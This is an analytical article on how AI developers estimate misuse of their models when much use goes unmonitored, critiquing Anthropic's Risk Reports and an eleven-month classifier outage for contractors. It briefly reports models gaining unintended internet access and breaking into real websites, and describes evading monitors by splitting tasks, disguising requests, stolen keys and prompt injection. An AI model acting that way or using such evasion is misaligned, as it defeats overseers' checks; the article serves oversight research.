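# How AI developers' risk assessments account for use they cannot observe

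## What can a developer see of how its models are used?

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish assessments of the harm people could do with these models, such as fraud, hacking, or making biological and chemical weapons. These assessments often conclude that real-world misuse is limited. Developers base that conclusion partly on tests before release and partly on the use they observe afterward, but they observe only some of it. A developer may keep no record of what a bank's employees ask, and it receives no data from a person who downloads a model and runs it at home. Unseen use is use that a developer does not monitor or has no record of. The amount of unseen use depends on how people access the model.

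### Three kinds of document

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the cards for its Claude models cover each model's capabilities and known limitations, some information about its training, and the results of safety tests, including red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Because the card comes out with the model, most of its evidence on misuse of that model is from tests.

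A risk report covers all of a developer's models together. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report describes how someone could cause serious harm with the company's models, which safeguards are in place, and whether the company has decided to continue developing and deploying the models. The reports go to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect board members. Outside parties also review the reports.

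A misuse report, also called a threat intelligence report, describes malicious users whom the developer has found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long example, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. Anthropic wrote it for other developers, who may recognise the same patterns on their own platforms, and for governments and civil society. The company warns that it picked the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The report therefore shows how particular groups worked, but not how common such groups are.

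### The path of a request

When someone sends a request to a model on the developer's own service, the developer's servers first check the account. People sign in, while programs that call the model through its application programming interface (API) present an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, lists further controls developers can add at this stage, such as identity verification, tiers of access and geographic restrictions.

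The account check identifies the account being used, which may not belong to the person using it. Anthropic's misuse report describes a group of cases involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts followed by extortion. They stole AI keys belonging to one of their victims and used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, their activity appeared in the account check as a legitimate customer's.

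Developers can also use a real-time classifier, a program that checks a request or an answer as the system processes it and can block it. Anthropic's version, called classifier guards, checks both the model's inputs and its outputs, and blocks information that someone would need for a chemical or biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways of building such a check. The simplest is to use an ordinary language model to classify a text as harmful or harmless. A developer can also train a model specially for this task, or attach a probe, a small program that detects warning patterns in the model's internal calculations. All of these methods use some computing time and add some delay, probes least, so a check that has to finish before the user sees an answer cannot be very elaborate.

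If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, because its developer has trained it to. Users can often get around this training by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. A classifier then checks the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it. Depending on the result, the system can block or change the answer, end the session, or flag the exchange for a person to review.

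The developer may then store the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API use for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it needs to protect its services or other people from harm. These logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier results.

Stored traffic allows offline monitoring, which is analysis after the event. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 quotes the company's earlier explanation that a classifier working on stored text can be slower and more thorough than a real-time one because no user is waiting for it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that old logs help developers find what their real-time classifiers miss. Human review is the last step. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and its own authorised employees use secured workstations to look at flagged exchanges and confirm or correct the classifier's decision.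 People are better than programs at ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and many customers do not want strangers to read their data.

### Blocking, recording and linking

A developer can have the ability to block, record or link requests without having the other two. Blocking stops a single request when it arrives. Recording keeps the request so that somebody can review it after a complaint or a police inquiry. Linking compares many requests across weeks and accounts to look for patterns.

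Linking related requests is a separate ability from checking each one. Suppose a user asks on Monday how to list the machines on a network, on Wednesday for a script that tests login pages, and on Friday, from another account, how to make traffic look ordinary. A system administrator might make any of these requests, so a classifier that checks them one at a time is unlikely to block them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a known weakness of one common type of classifier is that an attacker can split a task into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts.

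OpenAI writes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together. Anthropic similarly argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. Both companies were promoting new monitoring products at the time, which is a reason for some caution, but the reasoning can be judged without trusting them.

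Anthropic had earlier been less favorable toward offline monitoring. In its February Risk Report, it said it had given this monitoring less emphasis because the results had not been actionable enough to make it a priority. That passage concerned chemical and biological weapons, where the company relied on blocking, while its later case for stored data focused on cyberattacks and stolen credentials. Still, in the February report's main weapons scenario, a non-expert needs dozens of queries over weeks or months, and linking those queries could reveal this kind of use if the blocking failed.

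### Ways of reaching a model

The table shows what remains of these abilities on each route. Cloud platforms, which sell access to another developer's model with permission, have two rows because they work in two different ways.

| Route | Can the developer block a request? | Does it have records to search later? | Does it know the end user? | Who can cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Yes | Yes, for as long as it keeps conversations | It knows the account holder | The developer |
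| Standard API | Yes | Yes; at OpenAI, up to 30 days by default | It knows the customer, seldom the customer's own users | The developer; the customer, for its own users |
| Enterprise contract | Yes, except for users whom it has exempted | Depends on the contract | It knows the organisation, which knows its staff | The developer or the organisation |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) contract | Yes, one request at a time | Not the prompts and answers, with narrow exceptions | It knows the organisation | The developer or the organisation |
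| Cloud platform that runs the model itself (Amazon Bedrock) | Yes, where its classifiers run on the platform | No; the platform holds any records | No; the platform knows the account | The platform |
| Cloud platform that passes requests on (Claude in Microsoft Foundry) | Yes | Yes, for the newest models by default | The platform handles identity | The platform or the developer |
| Unauthorised reseller | Yes, if the request reaches its model | Yes, but under the reseller's account | No | The developer, account by account |
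| Downloaded weights | No | No | No | Nobody, for copies already made |

In its own app, a developer runs every stage of the path between the user and the model. It can search conversations, and it knows who the account holder is to the extent that the sign-up details are true. *Covered Models* lists Anthropic's most capable models, for which the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, both in its apps and elsewhere.

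Through the standard API, the developer sees much the same technical information but knows less about who is asking. The customer is usually another business, whose users sign in to its product rather than the developer's. A tutoring company, for example, might send the questions of ten thousand pupils through a single API key. The developer would see one busy customer and would find it hard to tell which odd requests came from the same pupil.

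Enterprise contracts vary because organisations negotiate them. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations have some control over how long the company keeps their data. Enterprise customers can also download logs of their own use, which OpenAI's compliance platform keeps for 30 days, so their security teams can do some investigating themselves.

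Some contracts also switch off the blocking. Anthropic exempts certain users from its classifier guards when their legitimate work requires it, after vetting them by hand. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people held them. A separate version of Claude for the US government runs without required classifier guards on isolated networks, for any number of authorised people with Secret or Top Secret clearances. Anthropic says it monitors how its trusted customers use the models and watches for leaks of their keys. The exemption figures are among the few published on the size of any route, and they count permissions rather than requests.

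Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic still applies real-time classifiers and account enforcement to ZDR traffic on its newest models. OpenAI's safety systems for ZDR also evaluate each interaction, but only individually. A ZDR customer who asks outright for a nerve agent recipe should therefore be blocked just as any other customer would be. But without the stored text, the developer cannot later analyze what the classifier let through, and it loses most of its means of linking one request to another.

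Developers can still see a little of the use covered by zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Whatever the contract, OpenAI retains images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and legally required reporting. Anthropic's older ZDR terms, in a copy from November 2025, applied only to the Claude API and let Anthropic keep data where it needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI also offers approved customers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which, like ZDR, keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but lets them use features that store data for other purposes. Under both options, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for making sure its users follow the rules.

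During 2026 Anthropic withdrew ZDR from its newest models, then temporarily restored it for eligible customers while it built a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own storage. When Anthropic announced that system and OpenAI announced its own answer to the same problem, neither said how many customers use ZDR or what share of traffic they account for. Anthropic said it had worked with more than 100 customers and that its conversations included a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. This indicates that the demand comes from very large organisations, but it doesn't show how many requests they send.

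When a developer's models are sold through a cloud platform, another company holds any records of their use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells many developers' models through Amazon Bedrock, where the models run in accounts that AWS owns and operates and the developers cannot access. AWS's retention rules, described in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, differ by model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, except for customers with a temporary ZDR arrangement, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS's *Data retention* says nothing has changed for Claude models older than Fable 5, and gives the example of Claude Opus 4.8, for which no data is stored whatever setting the customer picks. AWS does not pass the content to the developer in any of these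 cases.

So a developer can block requests on Bedrock without being able to read them. Anthropic tests the blocking by sending identical batches of prompts to its models on AWS, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checking that the same content is blocked on each. It is less clear whether Anthropic learns anything about real requests. In June 2026 AWS stated that it might share classifier metrics (summary results without the text) with developers. The November 2026 text for AWS's European cloud does not include this statement. If AWS finds a violation, it writes to the account's owner and can suspend access.

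Microsoft's platform, Foundry, uses both arrangements. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft analyses prompts and answers for signs of abuse. Larger customers may apply to have that monitoring modified, in which case there is no human review. For Claude, according to an answer on the help site Microsoft Learn, Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure that it manages, and Microsoft handles identity and billing. This gives Anthropic the text of prompts and answers but leaves the customer relationship with Microsoft.

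Unauthorised resellers sell access without the developer's permission, often through false accounts or stolen keys. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls services of this type shadow APIs and identifies 17 whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Among 92 projects from two 2024 conferences whose public code called a language model's API, 21, or more than a fifth, used at least one shadow API. This is weak evidence about resale outside research, and the group studied was narrow, since most of the researchers behind the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where some developers do not sell access.

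Resold requests can pass through the same classifiers as any others, and the developer may well keep them, but it misidentifies the customer. Hundreds of users can look like one account, and one user can look like several if the reseller rotates its keys, so the developer can't reliably link requests from the same user even when its records are complete. Some requests may never reach the developer, because a reseller may sell access to "GPT-5" but send the requests to another model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests, at three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test that compares a model's answers with those of known models.

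The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run, cannot see how downloaded copies are used. Each copy runs on the user's own machine, so the developer has no account to check, no request to block and no log. A responsible business might add classifiers to its copy, but a person who intends harm will not. The only safeguard included in the download is the model's training to refuse, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo it. Monitoring can be limited even when a cloud platform hosts such a model. AWS, for example, keeps flagged traffic for OpenAI's other models under a rule that excludes the open-weight gpt-oss models.

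## What does it show to find little misuse in the traffic that can be seen?

When a developer reports little misuse, it is describing what its monitoring found. To conclude that there is little misuse, a reader must also assume that the monitoring covered most of the model's use and caught most of the misuse it covered. Both assumptions may be true. But a developer that sees a tenth of its traffic and searches it badly could also find little misuse, and report that in good faith.

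### From cases found to cases that exist

Each assumption corresponds to a number. Coverage is the share of a model's use that a given form of monitoring reaches. The detection rate is the share of misuse within the monitored traffic that the monitoring finds. If misuse is exactly as common in hidden use as in visible use, then:

cases found = true cases × coverage × detection rate

The true total is the number of cases found, divided by the share of use the developer can see and by the share of cases its monitoring finds there. In an invented example, a developer finds 20 malicious campaigns in half a year. It can see 60% of use, and its monitoring finds half of the campaigns there. The visible traffic contained 40 campaigns (20 ÷ 0.5), and all use contained about 67 (40 ÷ 0.6). The developer missed about 47, including 20 in traffic it could see.

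The doubtful part is "exactly as common". Let r be the rate of misuse in hidden use divided by the rate in visible use. Then:

true cases = (cases found ÷ detection rate) × (1 + r × (1 − coverage) ÷ coverage)

When r is 1, the total is again 67. When r is 5, the hidden 40% contains about 133 campaigns and the total is about 173. When r is one fifth, the total is about 45. We can't determine which of these is right from the visible traffic alone. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage, still with 20 cases found and a detection rate of 50%.

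| Coverage | Total if r is one fifth | Total if r is 1 | Total if r is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41 | 44 | 62 |
| 60% | 45 | 67 | 173 |
| 30% | 59 | 133 | 507 |

At 90% coverage, a reader can be badly wrong about the hidden users and still be roughly right about the total, but at 30%, the total depends mostly on the reader's guess about r. Halving the detection rate doubles every figure in the table.

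Real figures are hard to put into the formula. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that total isn't a count of cases found, because one campaign may use hundreds of accounts and Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported countries. Some bans are also mistakes. Of 398,000 appeals in those six months, 42,000 succeeded. The cases in the company's misuse report can't be used as the count either, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

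Coverage depends on whether it is measured by accounts or by requests. A developer could store the traffic of 95% of its accounts but only 40% of its requests if a few large customers with zero data retention (ZDR) contracts send most of the requests. Coverage also depends on the form of monitoring. For ZDR traffic, it could be close to complete for openly harmful requests and zero for an attack spread over months, so a reader would need to calculate coverage separately for each kind of misuse.

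### Where malicious users go

There are good reasons to expect r to be above 1 on some routes. When a developer bans a user, that user leaves the visible traffic, and if he still wants a model, he will look for a route where nobody bans him. Retention policies are public, so people who have never been caught can also find out which routes keep records before they start a long fraud.

A downloaded model gives an attacker complete privacy, but he has to run it himself and can't use better models available only through a developer's servers. A stolen API key, like the one the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used, avoids both drawbacks. If the key's owner has a ZDR contract, the developer has no stored text to search afterward, however carefully it vetted the owner.

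Many attackers still use monitored services. The Hungarian news site 444 reported in *Maga az Anthropic adott ki közleményt arról, hogy próbálták „rosszindulatú szereplők” biológiai* (2026) that Anthropic had described five cases in which scientists got around its regional blocks to use Claude and tried to hide the purpose of their biological research. Others were careless. According to Anthropic, one ShinyHunters operator exposed the address of his own server and several of his bots' access tokens. These cases are weaker evidence than they look, though, because misuse reports include only people who were caught and would miss attackers who chose a route that avoided detection.

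For ZDR customers the argument mostly points the other way, and r could be well below 1. These customers are often large, identifiable firms that have applied for the arrangement and signed a contract, and their employees usually log in under their own names. A bank clerk who wanted help with a poison would take a risk by asking through the bank's account. The argument is weaker for a ZDR customer that runs a public app and passes on requests from strangers.

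A single value of r averages over very different groups. Suppose the hidden 40% of use in the worked example consists of 30 points of ZDR traffic, misused a fifth as often as visible traffic, and 10 points of resold access, misused five times as often. The ZDR traffic then contains 4 campaigns and the resold access about 33, which brings the total, including visible campaigns, to about 77. The developer could truthfully say that most of its unseen use comes from reputable companies, even though most of the hidden campaigns are in the resold access.

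The formula also covers only misuse of one developer's models. If an attacker gives up on Claude and downloads another company's model, the true total for Anthropic's models falls by one, but the attack may still go ahead.

### What it is worth to find nothing

When a developer finds no cases, the formula gives a total of zero whatever the coverage and detection rate, which can't be right. It is better to ask how likely the developer would be to find nothing if misuse were occurring.

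Suppose five real campaigns are under way and the developer has a 20% chance of catching each one, as it would with 40% coverage and a 50% detection rate. The chance of missing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Suppose also that a reader thought beforehand that the five campaigns were as likely to exist as not. Out of 200 such cases, the campaigns exist in 100, and the developer finds nothing in about 33 of those. It also finds nothing in the 100 cases without campaigns. The campaigns therefore exist in about 33 of the 133 cases where the developer finds nothing, so finding nothing should lower the reader's probability from 50% to about 25%. That is a real change, but it offers little reassurance because the campaigns still have a one in four chance of existing.

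With a 60% chance of catching each campaign, the developer would miss all five only 1% of the time, and the reader's probability would fall to about 1%. Finding nothing can therefore be weak or very strong evidence, and a reader who doesn't know the chance of catching a campaign can't tell which.

The calculation assumes that each campaign is caught or missed independently, which is generous to the developer. Five groups may all have heard of the same reseller, or one group may run all five campaigns. If the campaigns are either all in visible traffic or all in hidden traffic, then with 40% coverage and 50% detection the developer finds nothing 61% of the time, and the reader's probability falls only to 38%. The assumption matters more in the stronger example. If the 60% chance of catching each campaign comes from 75% coverage and 80% detection, the probability falls to 20% rather than 1%.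 Better detection would barely lower it further, because almost all the remaining doubt is about the quarter of use that the developer can't see.

Anthropic reports that its investigators found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce what the models can do in an attack. The safeguards may well explain the finding, but the models are also newer, so attackers had less time to try them. Because Anthropic stores prompts for its most capable models by default, finding nothing there should count for more than finding nothing on an older model used under zero data retention. How much more depends on how likely investigators are to detect misuse when it occurs.

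Even complete records don't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour by its own models. He points out that in one evaluation the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and broke into real websites in three incidents, before a large retrospective review revealed this. That monitoring was meant to catch misbehaving models rather than misbehaving customers, but a developer would be making the same argument if it said that it would have noticed serious misuse.

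### Reading a random sample

A developer can do better than wait for alarms by having people read a random sample of exchanges and reporting how many were harmful. If none were, the result still gives an upper limit on how common misuse is.

If a fraction p of all exchanges is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen exchanges include no harmful one is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a developer that finds no harmful exchanges in the sample can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in n exchanges are harmful. For a sample of 3,000, that is about 1 in 1,000.

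When traffic is large, even a low rate of misuse can mean many harmful exchanges. With 500 million exchanges (an invented figure), a rate of 1 in 1,000 allows half a million harmful ones. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, staff would have to read 30 million exchanges. Reading a random sample can therefore put a useful upper limit on the rate of common misuse, such as spam or romance scams, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a handful of people are working on a weapon.

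The limit also assumes that readers recognise every harmful exchange they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. They may recognise far fewer when misuse is spread over a series of exchanges that each look innocent alone. The limit applies only to the traffic the developer sampled, so finding no misuse in 3,000 consumer chats sets no limit on misuse through a cloud platform.

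For rare misuse, developers usually have a program pick out suspicious exchanges for people to read. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a model screen 133 million unfiltered contractor exchanges, and that staff read 92 of those it flagged and found no clearly concerning misuse. Screening makes much larger searches possible, but the 3/n rule no longer applies because people aren't reading a random sample, and the reliability of the result depends on the program's detection rate.

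### How well do misuse detectors work?

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested detectors that anyone can buy or download, including five specialised products and general-purpose models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all the openly harmful prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, flagged 63% of them, and LLM Guard flagged none. LLM Guard mainly detects jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, so the test partly measured something it wasn't built to do. The test had 30 harmful prompts in each category, and by the 3/n rule a detector that misses none of 30 could still miss up to about one in ten.

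Detectors have improved since then. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The best caught 93–96% of plainly worded harmful requests and answers. Qwen3Guard, a small specialised model, caught 95% of the requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1%.

False alarms matter because harmful requests are rare. Another model in the comparison, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless ones. Suppose a developer runs a detector this accurate on 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It flags about 94 of the harmful requests and about 30,000 harmless ones, so staff must review roughly 320 alerts for each real case. A developer without enough staff to do this will set the detector to flag fewer requests, and it will then miss more of the harmful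 ones.

Disguised requests are harder to detect. When Waibl and colleagues put requests into jailbreaks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 78% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. Lakera Guard caught 95%, but it also flagged 82% of harmless requests written in the same style, so it was mostly reacting to the style. The median detector caught about 12% of requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters.

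These figures are for single prompts, while the formula uses a detection rate for cases, which can be higher or lower. A campaign of ten harmful requests, each with an independent 20% chance of being caught, has an 89% chance of setting off at least one alarm. But a disguise that works once will probably work ten times, and a campaign of harmless-looking steps may never set off an alarm. Waibl and colleagues didn't test multi-turn conversations, AI agents or real traffic. So 95% is a fair estimate for blunt requests, but there is no comparable public figure for the patient attacker that offline monitoring is supposed to catch.

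Independent researchers have not been able to measure the detectors that the largest developers use on their own traffic. Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the in-house monitoring of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and knew of no public evaluation of it. A year later, Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's own classifiers because outsiders can't run them separately from Claude. Anthropic reports strong results from its own tests of them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes evaluations of automated offline monitoring, but these concern the company's internal use of its models. Developers evidently can test their monitors, and estimating customer misuse requires the same kind of test on customer traffic.

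### What a developer would have to publish

A reader could do the sum for a particular kind of misuse if the developer published the following for a stated period:

- **The share of requests that each form of monitoring reached, by route.** A sentence such as "we checked 98% of requests in real time and stored 55% for later analysis" would be enough for a first estimate. The developer should also say how it counts downloaded or resold copies, if it counts them at all.
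- **The detection rate, and how the developer measured it.** It could have testers run realistic campaigns inside normal traffic without warning the monitoring team. It could also check its monitoring against outside tips: if victims or police report ten campaigns and the monitoring had already found four, the detection rate is roughly 40%. Tips tend to involve the noisier campaigns, so the true rate may be lower.
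- **The number of confirmed cases, including zero, and what counts as a case.** Banned accounts and disrupted campaigns are different units.
- **The size of any random sample that staff read, where they drew it from, and how many harmful exchanges it contained.**
- **The rate of misuse that the developer assumes for each hidden route, and why.** Its evidence could include what ZDR customers found when they investigated their own staff.

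The last item is the hardest to supply, because a developer can't measure misuse that it can't see. It can still state how much hidden misuse its conclusion allows for. In the worked example, a developer that claimed fewer than 100 campaigns in total would be claiming that the rate of misuse in hidden use is less than 2.25 times the rate in visible use, and readers could then judge whether that is plausible.

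## What do Anthropic's Risk Reports say about use that went unchecked?

In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It based that rating largely on its real-time classifiers. In its second report, published in August, it disclosed that these classifiers had been off for about 50,000 contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, including when the first report came out. It also raised the February rating in retrospect.

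### What the February rating depended on

Anthropic used one argument for its weaker models and another for its stronger ones. It argued that the weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, would give an attacker little help even with full access. It cited a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with the internet but no Claude scored 25%, and people with a version of Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%. People with Opus 4, a stronger model, scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet group's score. That was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger protections, but Anthropic gave Opus 4 those protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

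If a model can't help an attacker, it doesn't matter whether Anthropic sees the attacker's requests. The argument for the weaker models therefore applies equally to ZDR contracts, cloud platforms and stolen keys, provided that the tests measure the right thing. Anthropic had some doubts about that, writing that it is hard to tell from such results how much Claude would help someone through a real project lasting months.

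For Opus 4 and most of the strong models since, Anthropic relied on blocking. Because it expected a non-expert to need help for weeks or months, it worried most about universal jailbreaks, which get past the classifiers on any dangerous question without making the answers much worse. As of February, it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since it launched its upgraded classifiers in May 2025.

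Anthropic looked for jailbreaks in two ways. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers a month had been trying. It also hires threat intelligence firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked API keys. The firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have got into the right forums. Hackers and outside testers found some jailbreaks, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. After reading the August report, thezvi noted that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what an attacker could find.

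None of this evidence came from customers' traffic. In 2025 Anthropic had described offline monitoring as a way to find jailbreaks that people were using and to measure how often new ones appeared, but by February it had given that work less priority. The rating therefore depended on the assumptions that the classifiers are hard to get past and that they run wherever people use the stronger models. The hackers and the dark web searches tested only the first assumption. To check the second, Anthropic relied on its identical test prompts across platforms and on a periodic inventory of where it had deployed its models.

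Anthropic redacted parts of this assessment. The published text does not mention ZDR, and it mentions cloud platforms only in connection with those test prompts and the US government's version of Claude. This omission barely weakens the argument about blocking, because the classifiers also run on ZDR traffic. Anthropic was more open about the limits of what it could see in the chapter on sabotage by AI models. It wrote that it knew less about how others used Opus 4.6 than about use inside the company, though it expected the public, major governments and even rival AI developers to use the model substantially.

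METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different chapter of the February report, the one on automated research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

### Users with permission to skip the classifiers

Anthropic has narrowed the exemptions that let some users work without the classifiers. Until November 2025 it exempted large organisations as a whole. Since then it has exempted individual employees who can show that they need an exemption. Anthropic called it "unlikely, though not implausible" that an attacker would pass the vetting or steal an exempt customer's key. It also expected to grant more exemptions over time.

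Monitoring matters most for exempt users, because no classifier blocks their harmful requests. If an exempt customer also had a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, Anthropic could neither block a request nor read it later. Anthropic's description of the exemptions does not address that combination. For the government version, the safeguards Anthropic cited were the government's own vetting of people and premises. Anthropic noted that millions of people hold a qualifying clearance, although they also need access to the isolated networks.

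rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another way of abusing an exemption that Anthropic considered in August. An attacker could use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an exempt customer's AI agent reads, to get the agent to do weapons work. Anthropic rated this as extremely unlikely, reasoning that anyone who could reliably hijack agents could already make money by using them for ordinary computing work without paying, and that as far as it knows, nobody has done this on a significant scale. The argument is sensible, but it again depends on Anthropic not having seen such hijacking. People do profit from hijacked access by simpler means, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did with a victim's stolen key.

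### Eleven months without blocking

AI companies pay people to chat with their models and rate the answers, then train the models on the ratings. Outside vendors' contractors do much of this work for Anthropic on what it calls human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through these platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

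The cause was a software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both the blocking and the log of traffic that the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic still had the transcripts, but nothing to indicate which ones to read.

The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Anthropic now says that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so a CB-1 threat actor is someone with that training who wants such a weapon. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

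The exemption figures in the February report were therefore misleading about how many people could use Claude without the classifiers. Excluding the government version, the report described roughly 10,000 people, and Anthropic had done some vetting of each person or their employer. The contractors outnumbered them about five to one.

In February, Anthropic had said that if its output classifiers went down and the models answered harmful requests, it would treat the period as somewhat like one in which a universal jailbreak was available, but worse. It expected such outages to be rare, and it expected a publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. For the contractors, the classifiers were off every day for eleven months. Anyone could use a public jailbreak, so the situations differ, but the contractors were still a large group of 50,000 lightly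 screened people.

Anthropic's routine checks missed the problem because they didn't use the contractors' route. Anthropic sent its test prompts to AWS, Google's cloud and its own platform, and the hackers looking for jailbreaks used a special copy of the model. One forbidden question from a contractor's account could have revealed the gap. Anthropic now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

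The August report describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the access path had already been open for several weeks.

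### What can a review of 133 million exchanges establish?

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors had deliberately asked for harmful material. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

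Staff read all 62 transcripts, so that group has no sampling error. The 30 others came from the remaining 378 (440 − 62). By the 3/n rule, up to about a tenth of those 378, or roughly 35 transcripts, could still have been harmful. This limit does not apply to the other 133 million exchanges.

The red-teaming transcripts were also the best place for a malicious contractor to hide. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that such a person could have got a red-teaming job, where asking how to make a weapon is part of the work. A malicious red-teamer's transcript might look the same as an honest colleague's, so reading all 378 would have removed the sampling error but might not have shown which red-teamers were malicious. It would help more to know how many of the exercises produced a useful answer, and whether anyone went far beyond the assigned tasks.

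For the remaining traffic, the number of harmful transcripts that could have gone undetected depends on how often Sonnet 5 missed harmful content. The table gives the largest number that could have existed while leaving at least a 5% chance that the review would find none.

| Chance of catching each harmful transcript | Harmful transcripts that could have existed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
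| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |

Even 58 transcripts would be a tiny share of the traffic, so the review is good evidence that contractors rarely misused the models in ways that Sonnet 5 had some chance of recognising. It is much weaker evidence that nobody did, because one person in Anthropic's main scenario needs dozens of answers, and 13 transcripts of a few exchanges each could contain that many. The table's figures also depend on Sonnet 5 catching or missing each transcript independently. If one careful contractor disguised every conversation in the same way, that assumption makes the review look more reliable than it is.

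It is hard to say which row of the table applies. Sonnet 5 may well do better than Sonnet 4.6, which missed some of the jailbreaks in the tests by Waibl and colleagues, but jailbreaks are only one way to disguise misuse. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A scan for harmful biology is least likely to catch those actors, and reviewers can't rule out that an ambiguous conversation came from one of them.

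The number of flags is also low, at about one transcript for every 110,000 exchanges. Anthropic marked a much larger share in a later search for models that had reached the open internet without permission. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the company marked 9.2 million of those transcripts, almost 2%, for closer review. The two searches looked for different things, and contractors may seldom have discussed dangerous biology. But most of the 1,197 flags were on Anthropic's own teams or on deliberate tests, which suggests that the scan picked out blatant cases. A looser setting would have given staff more to read and made the finding of no misuse more convincing.

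Anthropic presumably knows which red-teaming exercises were about biological weapons, so it could count how many of them Sonnet 5 failed to flag. That would give a miss rate for openly harmful requests, but not for disguised ones. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is reports such a figure.

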